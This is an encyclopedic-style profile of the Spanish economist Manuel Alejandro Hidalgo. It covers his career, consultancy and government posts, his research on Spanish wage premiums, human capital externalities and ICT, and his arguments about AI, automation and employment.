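# Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo, Spanish economist at Universidad Pablo de Olavide

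## Education, university post and public offices

Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo Pérez is a Spanish economist who studies the labour market, education, technology and regional growth. He teaches applied economics at Universidad Pablo de Olavide, a public university in Seville. Outside Seville, he is probably best known for *El empleo del futuro* ("The employment of the future"), a book on automation and jobs published by Deusto in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. He still comments on the subject. An interview in the November 2026 issue of Alternativas económicas, *El problema es qué tipo de trabajo habrá y en qué condiciones* ("The problem is what kind of work there will be and in what conditions"), introduces him as the book's author and mentions that he uses AI every day to prepare reports and classes.

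Hidalgo writes about Spanish economic policy in the press. At different times he has also been a paid adviser on it and helped to run it as a senior official in the Andalusian government.

He signs as Manuel Hidalgo, Manuel A. Hidalgo or Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo, which makes him easy to confuse with the economists César Hidalgo, known for work on the complexity of national economies, and Manuel Alejandro Cardenete, who is also Andalusian.

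### Training and first jobs

Hidalgo took a degree in economics at the University of Seville between 1991 and 1996. According to his staff profile at Universidad Pablo de Olavide, *Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo Pérez*, he then worked for several public bodies, chiefly the Institute of Statistics of Andalusia, the regional government's statistical office, from 1997 to 1999. He began teaching at Pablo de Olavide in 1998, when the university was a year old.

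Hidalgo did his graduate training at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, which awarded him a doctorate in economics in 2008, ten years after he started teaching. The date of his master's degree in economics is uncertain, as his staff profile lists 2004 but a July 2020 CV hosted by Universidad Pablo de Olavide (2020) lists 2001.

Hidalgo taught at university for ten years without a doctorate, which looks odd from outside Spain but is explained by his type of contract. The profile lists his first post as "associate professor type III (LRU)", a literal translation of *profesor asociado* under the 1983 university law. This was a temporary contract meant for specialists whose main job was elsewhere, though universities also used it to hire young academics who had not finished a thesis. An American associate professor, by contrast, usually has tenure.

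### What "professor" means here

Hidalgo has been a *profesor contratado doctor* since 2011. This is a permanent university post for holders of a doctorate, who are employed under contract rather than as civil servants. Spain created the category in 2001 and required candidates to pass an external assessment of their teaching and research before a university could hire them. The daily work is much like that of a *profesor titular*, the civil-service rank that most permanent Spanish academics used to aim for. Both posts rank below *catedrático*, or full professor. A 2023 law replaced the *contratado doctor* category with a similar one under another name, but Hidalgo's staff profile keeps the older title.

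English-language pages are often unclear about his academic rank, because in Spanish a *profesor* is anyone who teaches, from primary school upwards. The university translates his post as "Contracted Lecturer, holder of a PhD", which is clumsy but accurate. His profile at the Elcano Royal Institute, one of the think tanks he works with, uses "Professor" in one line and "Lecturer" in another. The nearest British equivalent is probably a permanent lecturer or senior lecturer.

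He belongs to the department of economics, quantitative methods and economic history. He has taught the Spanish economy, business cycles and forecasting, and applied economics to undergraduates in economic analysis and in finance, and to some master's students.

By the usual measures, his academic output was modest in 2020. His CV lists 168 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning that seven of his publications had at least seven citations each. Three had ten or more. The CV also lists one *sexenio*, dated May 2018, which a Spanish national committee grants for six years of research of sufficient quality. Much of his published work is on Spanish wages and provinces, and a good part of it is in Spanish-language journals. Such work rarely collects many citations, so the counts depend on the size of the audience as well as the merit of the papers. He was also a researcher on seven funded projects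 between 2006 and 2018, on subjects ranging from fiscal and labour policy to debt crises. Where the CV names a project's leader, it is a colleague at the university.

### Paid work for outside clients

Spanish academics often take on consultancy through their university, and the CV from Universidad Pablo de Olavide lists thirteen such contracts once duplicate entries are left out. The largest, worth €110,000, was an agreement with Microsoft in 2007 and 2008 to study the effect of information systems on economic growth, which his colleague José María Okean led. Six contracts carry Hidalgo's own name:

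| Years | Client | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Andalusian ministry of economy and finance | Advice on estimating and forecasting the regional economy | €11,000 |
| 2015 | Instituto de Marketing y Comunicación | Review of the variables in a gender inequality index for Andalusia | €5,200 |
| 2016–2018 | Foundation of the Seville Chamber of Commerce | Composite indicator of the Andalusian economy and monitoring of regional policy proposals | €8,000 |
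| 2017–2018 | Ciudadanos | Technical advice on the design of economic policy proposals | €11,296 |
| 2018 | Knowledge Sharing Network | Assessment of child poverty in Spain | €2,420 |
| 2018–2019 | Foundation of the Seville Chamber of Commerce | Extension of the indicator contract | €2,000 |

Of the six contracts, only the one with Ciudadanos bears on his independence as a commentator. Ciudadanos was a national party of the liberal centre-right, and the contract was for help designing its economic proposals. It is the largest of the six, slightly ahead of the regional ministry's 2001 contract, and it ran into the year *El empleo del futuro* was published. Hidalgo may have earned less than the contract's value, since universities normally keep a share. The work was paid technical advice, and the entry is no evidence that he was a member of the party.

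The rest of the list suggests that he consulted for several kinds of client, including the regional administration of Andalusia and business organisations. The Socialists governed Andalusia without a break from 1982 until January 2019, so his work for the administration in that period was for Socialist governments.

### Secretary general for the economy

The regional election of December 2018 ended the Socialists' long control of the Junta de Andalucía, the regional government. The conservative Partido Popular and Ciudadanos formed a coalition under Juan Manuel Moreno, with parliamentary votes from the far-right party Vox. The economy ministry went to Ciudadanos, and Rogelio Velasco, another economist, became its minister.

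On 5 February 2019 the new government replaced much of the senior administration. Junta de Andalucía's *BANHAP nº 650* (2019), a weekly bulletin of new legislation from the regional finance ministry, lists more than sixty decrees of that date, each dismissing or appointing one official. Decree 53/2019 removed Gaspar Llanes Díaz-Salazar as secretary general for the economy, and Decree 87/2019 named Hidalgo in his place. A *secretario general* in Andalusia ranks below the minister and the deputy minister, and such senior posts commonly change hands with the government.

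The office dealt with the region's economic policy, but in a narrow sense. Velasco's ministry covered the economy, research, business and universities, with a separate secretary general for universities, research and technology. A separate finance ministry handled tax, the budget, industry and energy. Employment policy belonged to yet another ministry, so Hidalgo, a labour economist, did not work in the department that ran it. The January decree that redrew the ministries, published in BOJA (2019), the region's official gazette, also gave the ministry of the presidency the job of helping Andalusian firms expand abroad.

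Hidalgo's one recorded duty outside the ministry was a seat on the governing council of the Agencia de Innovación y Desarrollo de Andalucía, the regional agency for innovation and development. BOJA's *Decreto 476/2019, de 28 de mayo* (2019) records the government's appointment of him and eleven others, in his case in his capacity as secretary general for the economy. He served with officials from other ministries, the secretary general of the Andalusian employers' confederation, a professor from Granada and the founder of a start-up. The same decree removed Llanes, who had held a seat since 2010.

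The date of Hidalgo's departure is less clear. The May decree shows him in office at the end of that month. The CV of July 2020 lists the university post as his current position and omits the post of secretary general. This suggests that he had returned to the university by then but does not prove it, because the CV dates the university post from 2011 with no break for his months in government. Later biographies describe the government post as a former one but do not say when or why he left.

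### EsadeEcPol and Elcano

Hidalgo's main affiliation outside the university is with EsadeEcPol, the economic policy centre that the Esade business school founded in 2019. On its *About us* page, EsadeEcPol describes itself as an independent think tank that tries to build political agreement around evidence-based policies. It publishes research on questions that Spanish politicians are debating and runs a unit that evaluates public programmes, partly through randomised experiments. Its advisory board includes Jordi Sevilla, a minister in the Socialist government of the mid-2000s; Alberto Nadal, a secretary of state under the Partido Popular; and Florentino Felgueroso, who wrote a paper with Hidalgo on graduate wages in Spain.

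Hidalgo has held two roles at EsadeEcPol, Esade's centre for economic policy. In May 2024 Esade listed him as senior fellow for digitalisation and the future of work. He has also helped direct an observatory that tracks how Spain spends its share of NextGenerationEU, the European Union's pandemic recovery fund. EsadeEcPol runs it with EY Insights, part of the consultancy EY. The October 2022 entry in EsadeEcPol's *NextGenEU Spain Observatory* names Hidalgo as co-director with Juan Pablo Riesgo, an EY partner and former secretary of state for employment. By May 2024 the *Observatory* listed Hidalgo and Ignacio Niño as co-directors. In November 2026 the centre's team page listed Hidalgo as both senior fellow and director of the Funds Observatory.

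Readers of a report on European funds should know about EY's part in the observatory, as well as the Ciudadanos contract. A consultancy has a commercial interest in a large programme of public spending, and EY Insights also publishes a monthly bulletin of alerts and news on the funds. EY's involvement does not discredit the observatory's work.

Hidalgo is a non-resident senior fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute, which means that he contributes from outside and has his post elsewhere. He is also a member of its scientific council. The institute is a Madrid foundation dating from 2001 that works mainly on foreign policy, security and the international economy, and its backers include ministries and large companies. His tie to it seems lighter than the one with EsadeEcPol, since the institute's site lists only one article by him. His profile there gives no starting date, but it mentions his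 columns in Cinco Días and the business pages of El País.

### The economy ministry's advisory council

Hidalgo's least documented affiliation is a seat on an advisory council to Spain's ministry of economy. It appears in *Manuel A. Hidalgo*, a speaker biography that the Basque government's website, Euskadi.eus, published for a 2024 employment congress. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the claim probably comes from Hidalgo. The biography does not give the council's full name, but it almost certainly means the Consejo Asesor de Asuntos Económicos (Advisory Council on Economic Affairs).

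Nadia Calviño, then economy minister in a Socialist-led government, set up this council with BOE's *Orden ETD/669/2020, de 8 de julio* (2020), an order in the state's official gazette. Its main rules are these:

- The minister chairs the council and appoints between ten and twenty experts.
- The full council meets at least three times a year, and its reports do not bind the ministry.
- Members work independently and without pay, apart from travel and subsistence costs.
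- They must keep the content of meetings confidential.
- A term lasts two years, with one renewal for another two.

Calviño's successor, Carlos Cuerpo, removed the limit on renewals in June 2025 through BOE's *Orden ECM/631/2025, de 10 de junio* (2025), arguing that longer service would make the advice more consistent. An expert who joined in 2020 would have reached the old four-year limit in 2024, the year of the Basque congress. Since the change, experts can serve indefinitely. Neither order lists the council's members, so the Basque biography is the only evidence for Hidalgo's seat, and it does not show when he joined or whether he is still a member. The profiles at EsadeEcPol and Elcano do not mention the council, but this proves little either way.

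If he did sit on it, the lack of a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The confidentiality rule is more awkward for a newspaper columnist, who may know more about a measure than he can publish. It also prevents outsiders from knowing what advice he gave or whether the ministry took it.

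## Research on wages, education and technology in Spain

Most of Hidalgo's academic research deals with what education is worth in the Spanish labour market and how technology changes that.

### The skill premium

The skill premium is the percentage by which graduates' wages exceed those of less educated workers. If graduates earn €1,800 a month on average and workers with only compulsory schooling earn €1,000, the premium is 80%. Economists usually explain changes in it by supply and demand. A larger supply of graduates pushes the premium down, while technology that makes graduates more useful to employers pushes it up.

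The standard equation, a version of which Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy applied to American wages in 1992, is:

ln(wS/wU) = constant + ((σ − 1)/σ) ln(AS/AU) − (1/σ) ln(S/U)

- ln is the natural logarithm.
- wS and wU are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers.
- S and U are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers.
- AS and AU measure how productive technology makes each group.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily firms can use one group in place of the other. The higher it is, the less a change in numbers affects wages.
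- The constant reflects the fixed weight of each group in production.

The equation assumes that firms compete for workers and pay each group what one more worker would add to output.

In a hypothetical case where σ is 1.5 and the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers rises by 30%, the last term changes by −(1/1.5) × ln 1.3, or −0.175, which cuts the relative wage by about 16%. If graduates had earned 1.80 times as much as unskilled workers, they would now earn 1.51 times as much, so the premium would fall from 80% to 51%. Demand would offset this fall only if AS/AU rose by 69%.

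In *A Demand-Supply Analysis of the Spanish Education Wage Premium* (2010), Hidalgo applied this framework to the 1980s and 1990s. He found that demand for education grew at a steady pace through both decades. The premium fell more slowly in the 1990s because the relative supply of educated workers grew more slowly. *Explaining the fall of the skill wage premium in Spain* (Felgueroso, Hidalgo and Jiménez-Martín, 2010) gives his estimates of the fall as 1.52% in the 1980s and 0.92% in the 1990s. These are probably annual rates, since a 1.5% fall over a whole decade would be too small to need much explanation.

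Surveys do not measure AS/AU, so economists infer it from the part of the wage change that supply does not explain. The size of that part depends on the value of σ, and so does a finding of steady demand.

### The puzzling fall

Hidalgo published *The Puzzling Fall of the Wage Skill Premium in Spain* with Florentino Felgueroso and Sergi Jiménez-Martín in the journal Manchester School in 2016. The figures below come from the first version, their 2010 paper.

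The fall was puzzling because the premium had been rising in the United States, Britain and Canada since the mid-1980s, and in most of continental Europe it was stable or falling only slowly. Among Spanish men working full time, those near the top of the pay scale earned 4.2 times as much as those near the bottom in 1995 and 3.3 times as much in 2006. Spaniards used the word *mileuristas* for people over thirty, often well educated, who earned no more than €1,000 a month.

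The growing supply of graduates was an obvious possible explanation for the fall in the wage premium. Between 1977 and 2009, the number of male graduates aged 25 to 29 rose 4.5-fold and the number of female graduates sixfold. But the premium also fell for graduates in graduate jobs, and Felgueroso and his co-authors wanted to know why.

They used a 4% sample of Spanish Social Security records, which follows people from job to job. Contributions stop rising above a legal ceiling, so the records don't show the full pay of high earners, many of them graduates, and the three economists had to estimate it. The records also miss many degrees, because their education data come from population registers that officials rarely update. In *Estimating Human Capital Externalities*, Hidalgo-Pérez and García-Fontes (2013) found that 10.1% of workers in the Social Security sample had a college education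 in 2005, against 24.8% in the official labour force survey. The gap had doubled since 1995, when the shares were 9.1% and 16.4%. If a growing number of graduates were recorded as less educated, the premium could seem to fall when it had not.

For that reason the comparison with a separate survey of wages is important. The table shows how much more university graduates earned than workers with only compulsory education:

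| Wage measure | Men, 1995 | Men, 2006 | Women, 1995 | Women, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, Social Security records | 88.4% | 69.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Monthly, wage structure survey | 107.7% | 94.9% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Hourly, wage structure survey | 112.9% | 94.0% | 80.2% | 64.3% |

The men's premium fell by 13 to 19 percentage points on every measure, so bad records are unlikely to explain the fall. The women's premium fell clearly only in the hourly figures. Felgueroso and his co-authors left women out of the main analysis because the Social Security data do not identify part-time work well. Their explanation therefore covers men, chiefly those aged 30 to 44, although the hourly figures suggest that the women's premium fell similarly.

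### Mismatch, experience and tenure

The first explanation they tested was mismatch, meaning graduates in jobs that do not need a degree. They counted graduates as mismatched if their jobs fell below the top two Social Security categories, which cover managers and graduate occupations. Mismatch can lower the average premium without changing anyone's pay. If well-matched graduates earn 100% more than unskilled workers and mismatched ones earn 40% more, a drop in the well-matched share from 70% to 50% lowers the average premium from 82% to 70%.

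Something similar happened in Spain, where the well-matched share fell for most of the period. But the premium for well-matched men also fell after 1997, so mismatch alone could not explain the decline.

The second explanation was that experience no longer raised graduates' wages as much as it used to. This is hard to measure, because men who stay in a firm for years may be more able or better suited to the job than those who leave, and would earn more anyway. Felgueroso and colleagues therefore used a method of Christian Dustmann and Costas Meghir, looking separately at men who had lost a job through a closure or mass layoff and found another. These men had not chosen to leave, and they all started with no seniority in the new firm. The three economists also predicted each man's experience and, in the wage equation, controlled for the difference between his actual and predicted experience.

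They compared 1988–1996 with 1997–2008. In the later period, an extra year of general work experience raised wages less than before for graduates and more than before for less educated men. The wage gain from experience in the same industry fell for both groups, and fell more for graduates. For well-matched graduates, the gain from the first five years in a firm also fell, while the gain from longer service stayed about the same.

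In 2010 they blamed the narrowing graduate pay gap on temporary contracts, which kept well-matched graduates from building up experience and time in one firm. This is plausible, but temporary work also spread among less educated men. Their average time in one firm fell by 3.7 years between 1988 and 2008, against 2.0 years for graduates, so shorter tenure alone would not obviously narrow the gap. The published abstract of *The Puzzling Fall of the Wage Skill Premium in Spain* gives an explanation that fits the estimates better, attributing part of the fall to mismatch and pointing to a smaller difference between graduates and others in the wage returns to experience and tenure.

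From 1997, less educated men earned less in regions where ICT (computers, software and networks) made up more of the capital stock, while graduates' pay showed no clear effect. ICT would thus have raised graduates' wage premium, so something else must have more than offset this effect. Well-matched graduates from large age groups also seemed to earn less, as they would if they competed mainly with people their own age, but the evidence was weak. Before the corrections for selection, the estimate was statistically significant only for men who had lost their jobs.

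Other economists reached similar conclusions with different methods. In *Declining returns to skill and the distribution of wages* (2012), Raquel Carrasco, Juan F. Jimeno and Ana Carolina Ortega linked the falling premium to both the supply of graduates and the growing share of low-skilled jobs. The later version, *Returns to Skills and the Distribution of Wages*, reports that wage inequality rose again after 2006 and was roughly back to its 1995 level by 2010. The pay compression that Hidalgo and his co-authors set out to explain was therefore short-lived.

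### Human capital externalities

A human capital externality is the gain in productivity or wages that one person's education brings to others nearby. For example, an engineer may teach colleagues something useful, or a firm may install better machines in a province where it can find people to run them. Large gains of this kind strengthen the case for subsidising education, since students have little reason to take other people's wages into account.

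The effects of educated workers on the productivity of their colleagues and of machines are difficult to measure because educated people move. In 2000, average monthly wages ranged from €1,180 in Cuenca, in central Spain, to €1,726 in Álava, in the Basque Country. If graduates leave Cuenca for Álava, education and wages will be correlated across provinces even if neither colleagues nor machines become more productive.

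A second problem would remain even if nobody moved. According to the supply-and-demand equation, more graduates make less educated workers relatively scarce, which raises their wages. Ciccone and Peri showed in *Identifying Human Capital Externalities* that the usual method wrongly counts this wage increase as an externality. The method, called Mincerian after the economist Jacob Mincer, removes the effect of each worker's own education and experience from individual wages, then checks whether the remainder is higher where average schooling is higher.

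Their alternative, the constant composition method, holds the mix of workers fixed when calculating a province's average wage. For example, a province might have 80 less educated workers and 20 graduates. If a few more graduates arrive, lowering graduates' pay by €40 a month and raising everyone else's by €10, the original hundred workers' average wage stays the same because the gains and losses are both €800. If that average rises instead, the extra education has raised productivity by more than graduates receive in their own pay.

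García-Fontes and Hidalgo (2016) applied both methods to Spain's 50 provinces between 1995 and 2010, in an article with the same title as their 2013 working paper. In the working paper they used 6.5 million wage observations, but the final estimate is based on the change in each province over three five-year periods, or 150 data points.

To deal with migration they used instruments, meaning variables that should affect a province's schooling but influence its wages only through schooling. The main one was the share of people aged 10 to 19 five years earlier. A province with many teenagers will soon have many young workers, who in Spain have more schooling than the people retiring. The results, as the gain in wages from one more year of average schooling, were:

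| Method | Without instruments | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Constant composition | 0.3–2.4% | 3.2–8.9% |
| Mincerian | 1.3–3.9% | 5.5–13% |

The ranges reflect different age groups and ways of measuring education. The higher figures are large compared with the gain to the person who gets the extra year, which most studies put at 5% to 12%.

Hidalgo-Pérez and García-Fontes had expected the Mincerian figures to be too high, but by less than they found. Using a graduate premium of 40% and an earlier Spanish estimate of 1.6 for σ, they predicted a bias of about 25% (0.4 divided by 1.6). In one pair of estimates, the Mincerian figure was 13% and the constant composition figure was 4.8%. With so few data points, though, the gap was statistically significant for only one of the four pairs they tested, and only at the loosest conventional level.

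A bigger worry is how much the instruments change the results. Migration should make the simple estimates too high, so correcting for it should lower them, but they rose, in one case from 0.6% to 4.8%. Hidalgo-Pérez and García-Fontes suggest that migration between provinces was small and that years of schooling are a poor measure of human capital, which pulls the simple estimates towards zero. Measurement error can have this effect, but it could explain an eightfold difference by itself only if about seven-eighths of the measured variation in schooling were noise. Alternatively, wages in young provinces may have grown faster for a separate reason, such as catching up from a low starting point. The instruments passed the standard tests, but those mainly check whether different instruments give similar estimates.

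The evidence that some externality exists in Spain is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Two earlier Spanish studies, one using differences between regions and the other data on firms, estimated it at 4% to 5%. American results are mixed, and Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found no such effect across US states between 1960 and 1980. A 2009 forerunner on Spanish regions by Hidalgo and Garcia-Fontes attributed half of the growth in real wages between 1981 and 2001 to externalities, which is a large claim to base on an estimate that varies so much with the method.

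### Technology and the demand for labour

Hidalgo's third main subject is how employers change their workforce when computers become cheaper. In *Labor Demand and Information Technologies* (2008), Hidalgo, Rodríguez López and O'Kean Alonso studied Spanish industries from 1980 to 2005 using EU KLEMS, a database of output, labour and capital by industry. They grouped workers into high, medium and low skill levels and separated information and communications technology (ICT) from other capital.

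ICT became cheaper throughout the period, both in absolute terms and relative to labour and other equipment. The researchers estimated a cost function, an equation linking an industry's costs to the prices of everything it uses, to work out how cheaper ICT affected the employment of each kind of worker. ICT is a substitute for a kind of worker if firms employ fewer of them as it gets cheaper, and a complement if they employ more.

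The less skilled workers were, the more easily ICT could replace them, while high-skilled workers strongly complemented it. Over the period, the medium- and high-skilled shares of employment rose by 21% and 12%, and the low-skilled share fell. These figures are probably percentage points, given how fast the number of graduates was growing.

Most of the change took place within industries, so shifts between them, such as from farming to services, were not the main cause. Technology could explain this, since a bank with computers needs different staff from a bank without them. But the same pattern would appear if every industry replaced retiring workers with younger people who had more schooling. The shift in employment shares is consistent with both explanations, so the case for technology depends on the cost estimates.

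In *Labor demand and ICT adoption in Spain* (2016), Hidalgo Pérez, O'Kean Alonso and Rodríguez López repeated the finding on skills and connected it to Spain's poor productivity. Spain was slow to adopt ICT, and its productivity per hour had been trending downward since the mid-1990s. They argued that the two facts were related and, based on a separate regression analysis, suggested that some labour market institutions probably contributed to both.

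The fall in the graduate premium is consistent with ICT helping graduates. In the equation, the premium falls if the supply of graduates grows faster than demand for them, and slow adoption of ICT would have slowed the growth in demand.

### Regional and political papers

Hidalgo's regional research is less prominent than his work on wages. In 2011 he and Juan Manuel Espejo Benítez published an indicator of competitiveness for the Spanish provinces in Revista de Estudios Regionales. Such indicators make places easier to compare by combining several statistics into one score, but the score depends on which statistics are included and how they are weighted. He had earlier worked on a project on the role of capital and innovation in Andalusia's income per head, which received €20,000 in funding in 2007. He also contributed to a book on the region's economy by the Spanish bank BBVA.

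Two of his working papers are further from his usual subjects. One from 2018 is about why the US economy has grown faster under Democratic than Republican presidents, and one from 2019 is about political business cycles in Brazil.

### Output and citations

Hidalgo's July 2020 CV from Universidad Pablo de Olavide lists seven journal articles, three of them from 2016. His CitEc citation profile, updated in September 2026, lists only three articles and omits the published versions of the externalities and ICT studies, among others. It also lists 18 working papers, or 14 if different versions of the same work are counted once. These include one with Benedetto Molinari on learning new technology and wage polarisation, and one with Guido Matias Cortes on changes in the return to skills.

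The citation counts differ even more. CitEc lists 27 citations and an h-index of 3, and appears to leave out another 11 citations in which he or a co-author cited their own work. The CV's figures are six years older but higher, at 168 and 7. The CV does not name its index, but it is probably Google Scholar, which also counts theses, books and reports. CitEc covers only economics papers in the RePEc archive that its software can read.

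Hidalgo's 2010 paper on the skill premium is his most cited work in two RePEc listings, with 12 citations on CitEc and 14 on EconPapers' *Details about Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo*. According to IDEAS's *Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo*, the works that cite it include a 2017 Economic Journal article by Stéphane Bonhomme and Laura Hospido on Spanish earnings inequality and a 2011 OECD paper on reforming the Spanish labour market. *The schooling response to a sustained Increase in low-skill wages* (Lacuesta, Puente and Villanueva, 2020), on how young Spaniards' education responded to better pay for low-skilled work, also cites it.

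## The argument about automation and AI

Hidalgo's papers on computers and employment covered Spanish industries between 1980 and 2005. In his 2018 book for general readers, *El empleo del futuro*, he asked how machines would affect jobs in the future. He still holds the book's main claim, that technology changes work and makes some of it worse but does not end it. Since then he has become more worried about graduates and people starting their careers.

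### The 2018 book

The book is about whether technological unemployment is inevitable. The term, which John Maynard Keynes popularized in 1930, means lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. Many people feared it in the 2010s. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and newspapers repeated the figure for years.

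According to Planeta de Libros' synopsis of *El empleo del futuro* (2018), Hidalgo argues that technology eliminates many occupations but that history shows it ends up creating more jobs than it destroys, and he advises readers on how to stay employable and companies on how to prepare.

José Manuel Iglesias Granda gives a fuller account of the book in his 2020 review in Razón y Fe, a Jesuit journal. He writes that Hidalgo thought pessimistic views dominated the debate and wanted to put them into perspective. The book begins with history from the first Industrial Revolution onward, goes on to current changes and new forms of employment, and ends with the problems they raise. Work has changed a great deal since that revolution, but people have always kept a central role in the economy, so Hidalgo sees no historical basis for the fear that machines will replace them.

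This is good evidence about the total number of jobs over long periods, but a technology that eventually creates more jobs than it destroys can still ruin the working lives of people who lose theirs. In early nineteenth-century Britain, real wages lagged behind output per worker for decades, and handloom weavers' earnings collapsed.

According to Iglesias Granda, Hidalgo warned repeatedly that digital technology could speed up the decline of working conditions, especially for people who failed to keep up. He also thought that digital platforms, outsourcing and market power could damage the welfare state and rights that workers had already won. He argued that governments should steer technological change and quickly pass laws to protect workers against large employers.

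Iglesias Granda calls Hidalgo a techno-optimist, though not a naive one, and objects mainly to the laws Hidalgo proposes as a remedy. He argues that large companies control the digital transformation and obviously do not want such laws, so he finds Hidalgo's call to action rather hollow and asks whom it is addressed to.

Spain has since shown that a government can legislate against the wishes of platform companies, though getting them to comply may take years. A 2021 law, known as the *ley rider*, presumes that couriers for delivery platforms are employees. Glovo, a delivery company based in Barcelona, kept using self-employed couriers and announced only in December 2024 that it would employ them.

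### A wider threat

Hidalgo returned to the subject in February 2024, just over a year after the release of ChatGPT, with *The Risks of the AI Revolution*. The column appeared in Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy site where he had been economics editor. He described how earlier machines had taken over routine tasks, which reduced the number of medium-skilled jobs, especially in industry, and made cognitive and social work more valuable. The main harms were the loss of these medium-skilled jobs and higher wage inequality.

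Education used to protect people against automation. Hidalgo's research had found that computers replaced less skilled workers most easily and complemented the highly skilled. In the column he argued that AI could reduce the range of work in which even skilled workers feel safe. He was already concerned about bad jobs, but the synopsis and the review of the 2018 book do not mention a threat to graduates, so this is probably the largest change in his position.

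He still did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment. He wrote that a new technology destroys the jobs whose main tasks it can do, while higher productivity helps to create others. He expected a larger effect on how income is divided, and concluded that "inequality will be the main factor to watch, not technological unemployment."

That inequality is partly between workers and partly between workers and company owners. For the second kind, Hidalgo relied on *The Profit Paradox*, in which the economist Jan Eeckhout argues that growing market power has concentrated profits in the firms that produce new technology. Hidalgo also worried about politics, because a handful of companies control a technology that everyone may come to need, and because AI makes it easier to manipulate public opinion with false information. The column does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI.

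His proposals in 2024 were broader than the worker-protection laws he had called for in the book. He wanted governments to:

- regulate AI without preventing it from creating value
- monitor the pace of automation
- help displaced workers to retrain and change jobs
- encourage research on AI that complements people, especially in low- and medium-skilled work.

These are reasonable aims, but he did not say what they would cost or how fast automation would have to advance before a government should slow it down.

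### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the November 2026 interview in Alternativas económicas, the journalist Mariana Vilnitzky asked Hidalgo what people would be needed for, now that AI writes, programs and prepares reports. He used her job as an example. A journalist interviews people, looks for information, makes phone calls, uses audio and video software, and writes. Technology automates or eases some of these tasks, but not necessarily all, and a person still has to turn them into a finished product. If AI does practically all the tasks of a job, the job can disappear. He said this has happened before and will happen again.

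Forecasts of automation differ greatly depending on whether they assess tasks or whole jobs. Frey and Osborne had assessed whole occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at what individual workers do, which varies a lot within an occupation, and estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 rich countries were at high risk. Their estimate and Frey and Osborne's both predate generative AI, so neither is a good guide to current risk.

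Taken together, the column and the interview give this argument:

1. A job is made up of many tasks, and technology usually takes over only some of them.
2. A person still has to combine the tasks.
3. Higher productivity creates new work, so employment as a whole survives.
4. Some people will nevertheless move to worse-paid jobs.
5. Young people may lose opportunities to learn.

The productivity claim comes from the 2024 column. The points about pay and young people come from Vilnitzky's introduction to the interview, where she summarises his views in her own words.

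The number of workers a firm needs depends heavily on how many tasks AI leaves to them. In a hypothetical firm, 100 people do the same job, which consists of ten tasks that each take equal time. If AI takes over six tasks and output stays the same, the firm needs only 40 people for the other four. If customers buy 2.5 times as much, it needs 100 people again.

| Tasks AI takes over | Staff needed for the old output | Sales needed to keep 100 jobs |
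|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 70 | 1.4 times the old level |
| 6 of 10 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 9 of 10 | 10 | 10 times |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | No level is enough |

The required growth rises slowly at first and then very fast, so a job can survive several rounds of automation and disappear in the last one.

### Will demand grow enough?

Sales grow mainly because automation makes the product cheaper. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost, the AI is free and competition forces the firm to pass on all its savings. The price then falls by 60%. All 100 jobs survive if customers keep spending the same total amount, because their money now buys 2.5 times as much. But if wages are only half of the firm's costs, the price falls by 30%, and keeping all the jobs still requires sales of 2.5 times the old level, which few products would reach after a price cut of that size.

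Market power makes the problem worse because a dominant firm can keep part of the saving as profit instead of cutting its price. In the 2024 column, Hidalgo treats concentration as a cause of inequality, but concentration also weakens his case on employment.

Automation has changed some jobs and replaced others. Conversable Economist (2026) describes how the internet made it easier to look up cited articles, which used to require a walk to the library stacks. The person who did this work still has the job and now checks many more articles. The blog's example of outright replacement is the telephone switchboard operator. People went on to make far more calls, but the automatic exchange did nearly everything an operator did.

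Hidalgo's argument does not require every firm to keep its staff, because customers who save money on one product can spend it on others and create jobs there. This works only if customers have the money. *Economistas revelan cómo la IA afectará la economía y el empleo* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes a model from Wharton and Boston University in which firms race to automate and end up destroying consumption.

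A simplified example, with numbers not taken from the model, shows how that can happen. Ten firms each employ one worker for €100, and the workers spend all their pay equally across the ten firms. An AI system that does the same work costs €60, and none of that money comes back to the firms as sales. If one firm replaces its worker, it saves €40 and loses €10 in sales, so it gains €30. If all ten do the same, each saves €40 but loses €100 in sales, leaving it €60 worse off.

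The result changes if the workers find other income. If each of them soon earns €80 elsewhere, each firm loses only €20 in sales and comes out ahead. The firms break even if each worker earns €60. El Economista's *¿La IA puede destruir la economía de México y el mundo?* (2026), which appears to describe the same model, also reports that the outcome depends on how fast workers find new sources of income. The model shows that automation can do harm when workers are slow to find new income, but not that it must reduce employment. It also suggests that Hidalgo's policies for displaced workers would protect other people's jobs as well as theirs.

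Evidence on total employment was still mixed in early 2026. An expert interviewed by Fundación la Caixa (2026) said that some studies found employment rising, others found it falling, and data were seriously lacking. The economist Antonio Cabrales of Universidad Carlos III in Madrid judged in *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación* (2026) that generative AI was reorganising tasks more than eliminating jobs, a view close to Hidalgo's.

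### How many people must combine the tasks?

Even if a person must always put the pieces together, one person may be enough for work that used to need many. Suppose ten programmers each write a tenth of a program, and one of them could check and combine the parts if AI wrote them all. Hidalgo would still be right that the work needs a person, but the firm would have to sell ten times as many programs to keep all ten programmers, and needing a person on each program does not guarantee that demand.

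How much supervision AI needs depends partly on how easily someone can check its work. Engineers who use it to translate a program into another programming language can automatically test the new program against the old one. A journalist has no finished article to check a draft against, and someone has to decide what the story is. Hidalgo's claim is probably stronger for work like the journalist's, but it depends on what AI can do now and could stop being true.

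### Worse-paid work

Losing a job to a machine can cut a person's pay even when other work is plentiful. Ten years spent learning one company's products and procedures make a worker more valuable there, but a new employer has no reason to pay for that knowledge. If AI makes a worker's skills less valuable across a whole occupation, moving to a similar job elsewhere does not help much, and the worker may have to start again in another line of work at lower pay.

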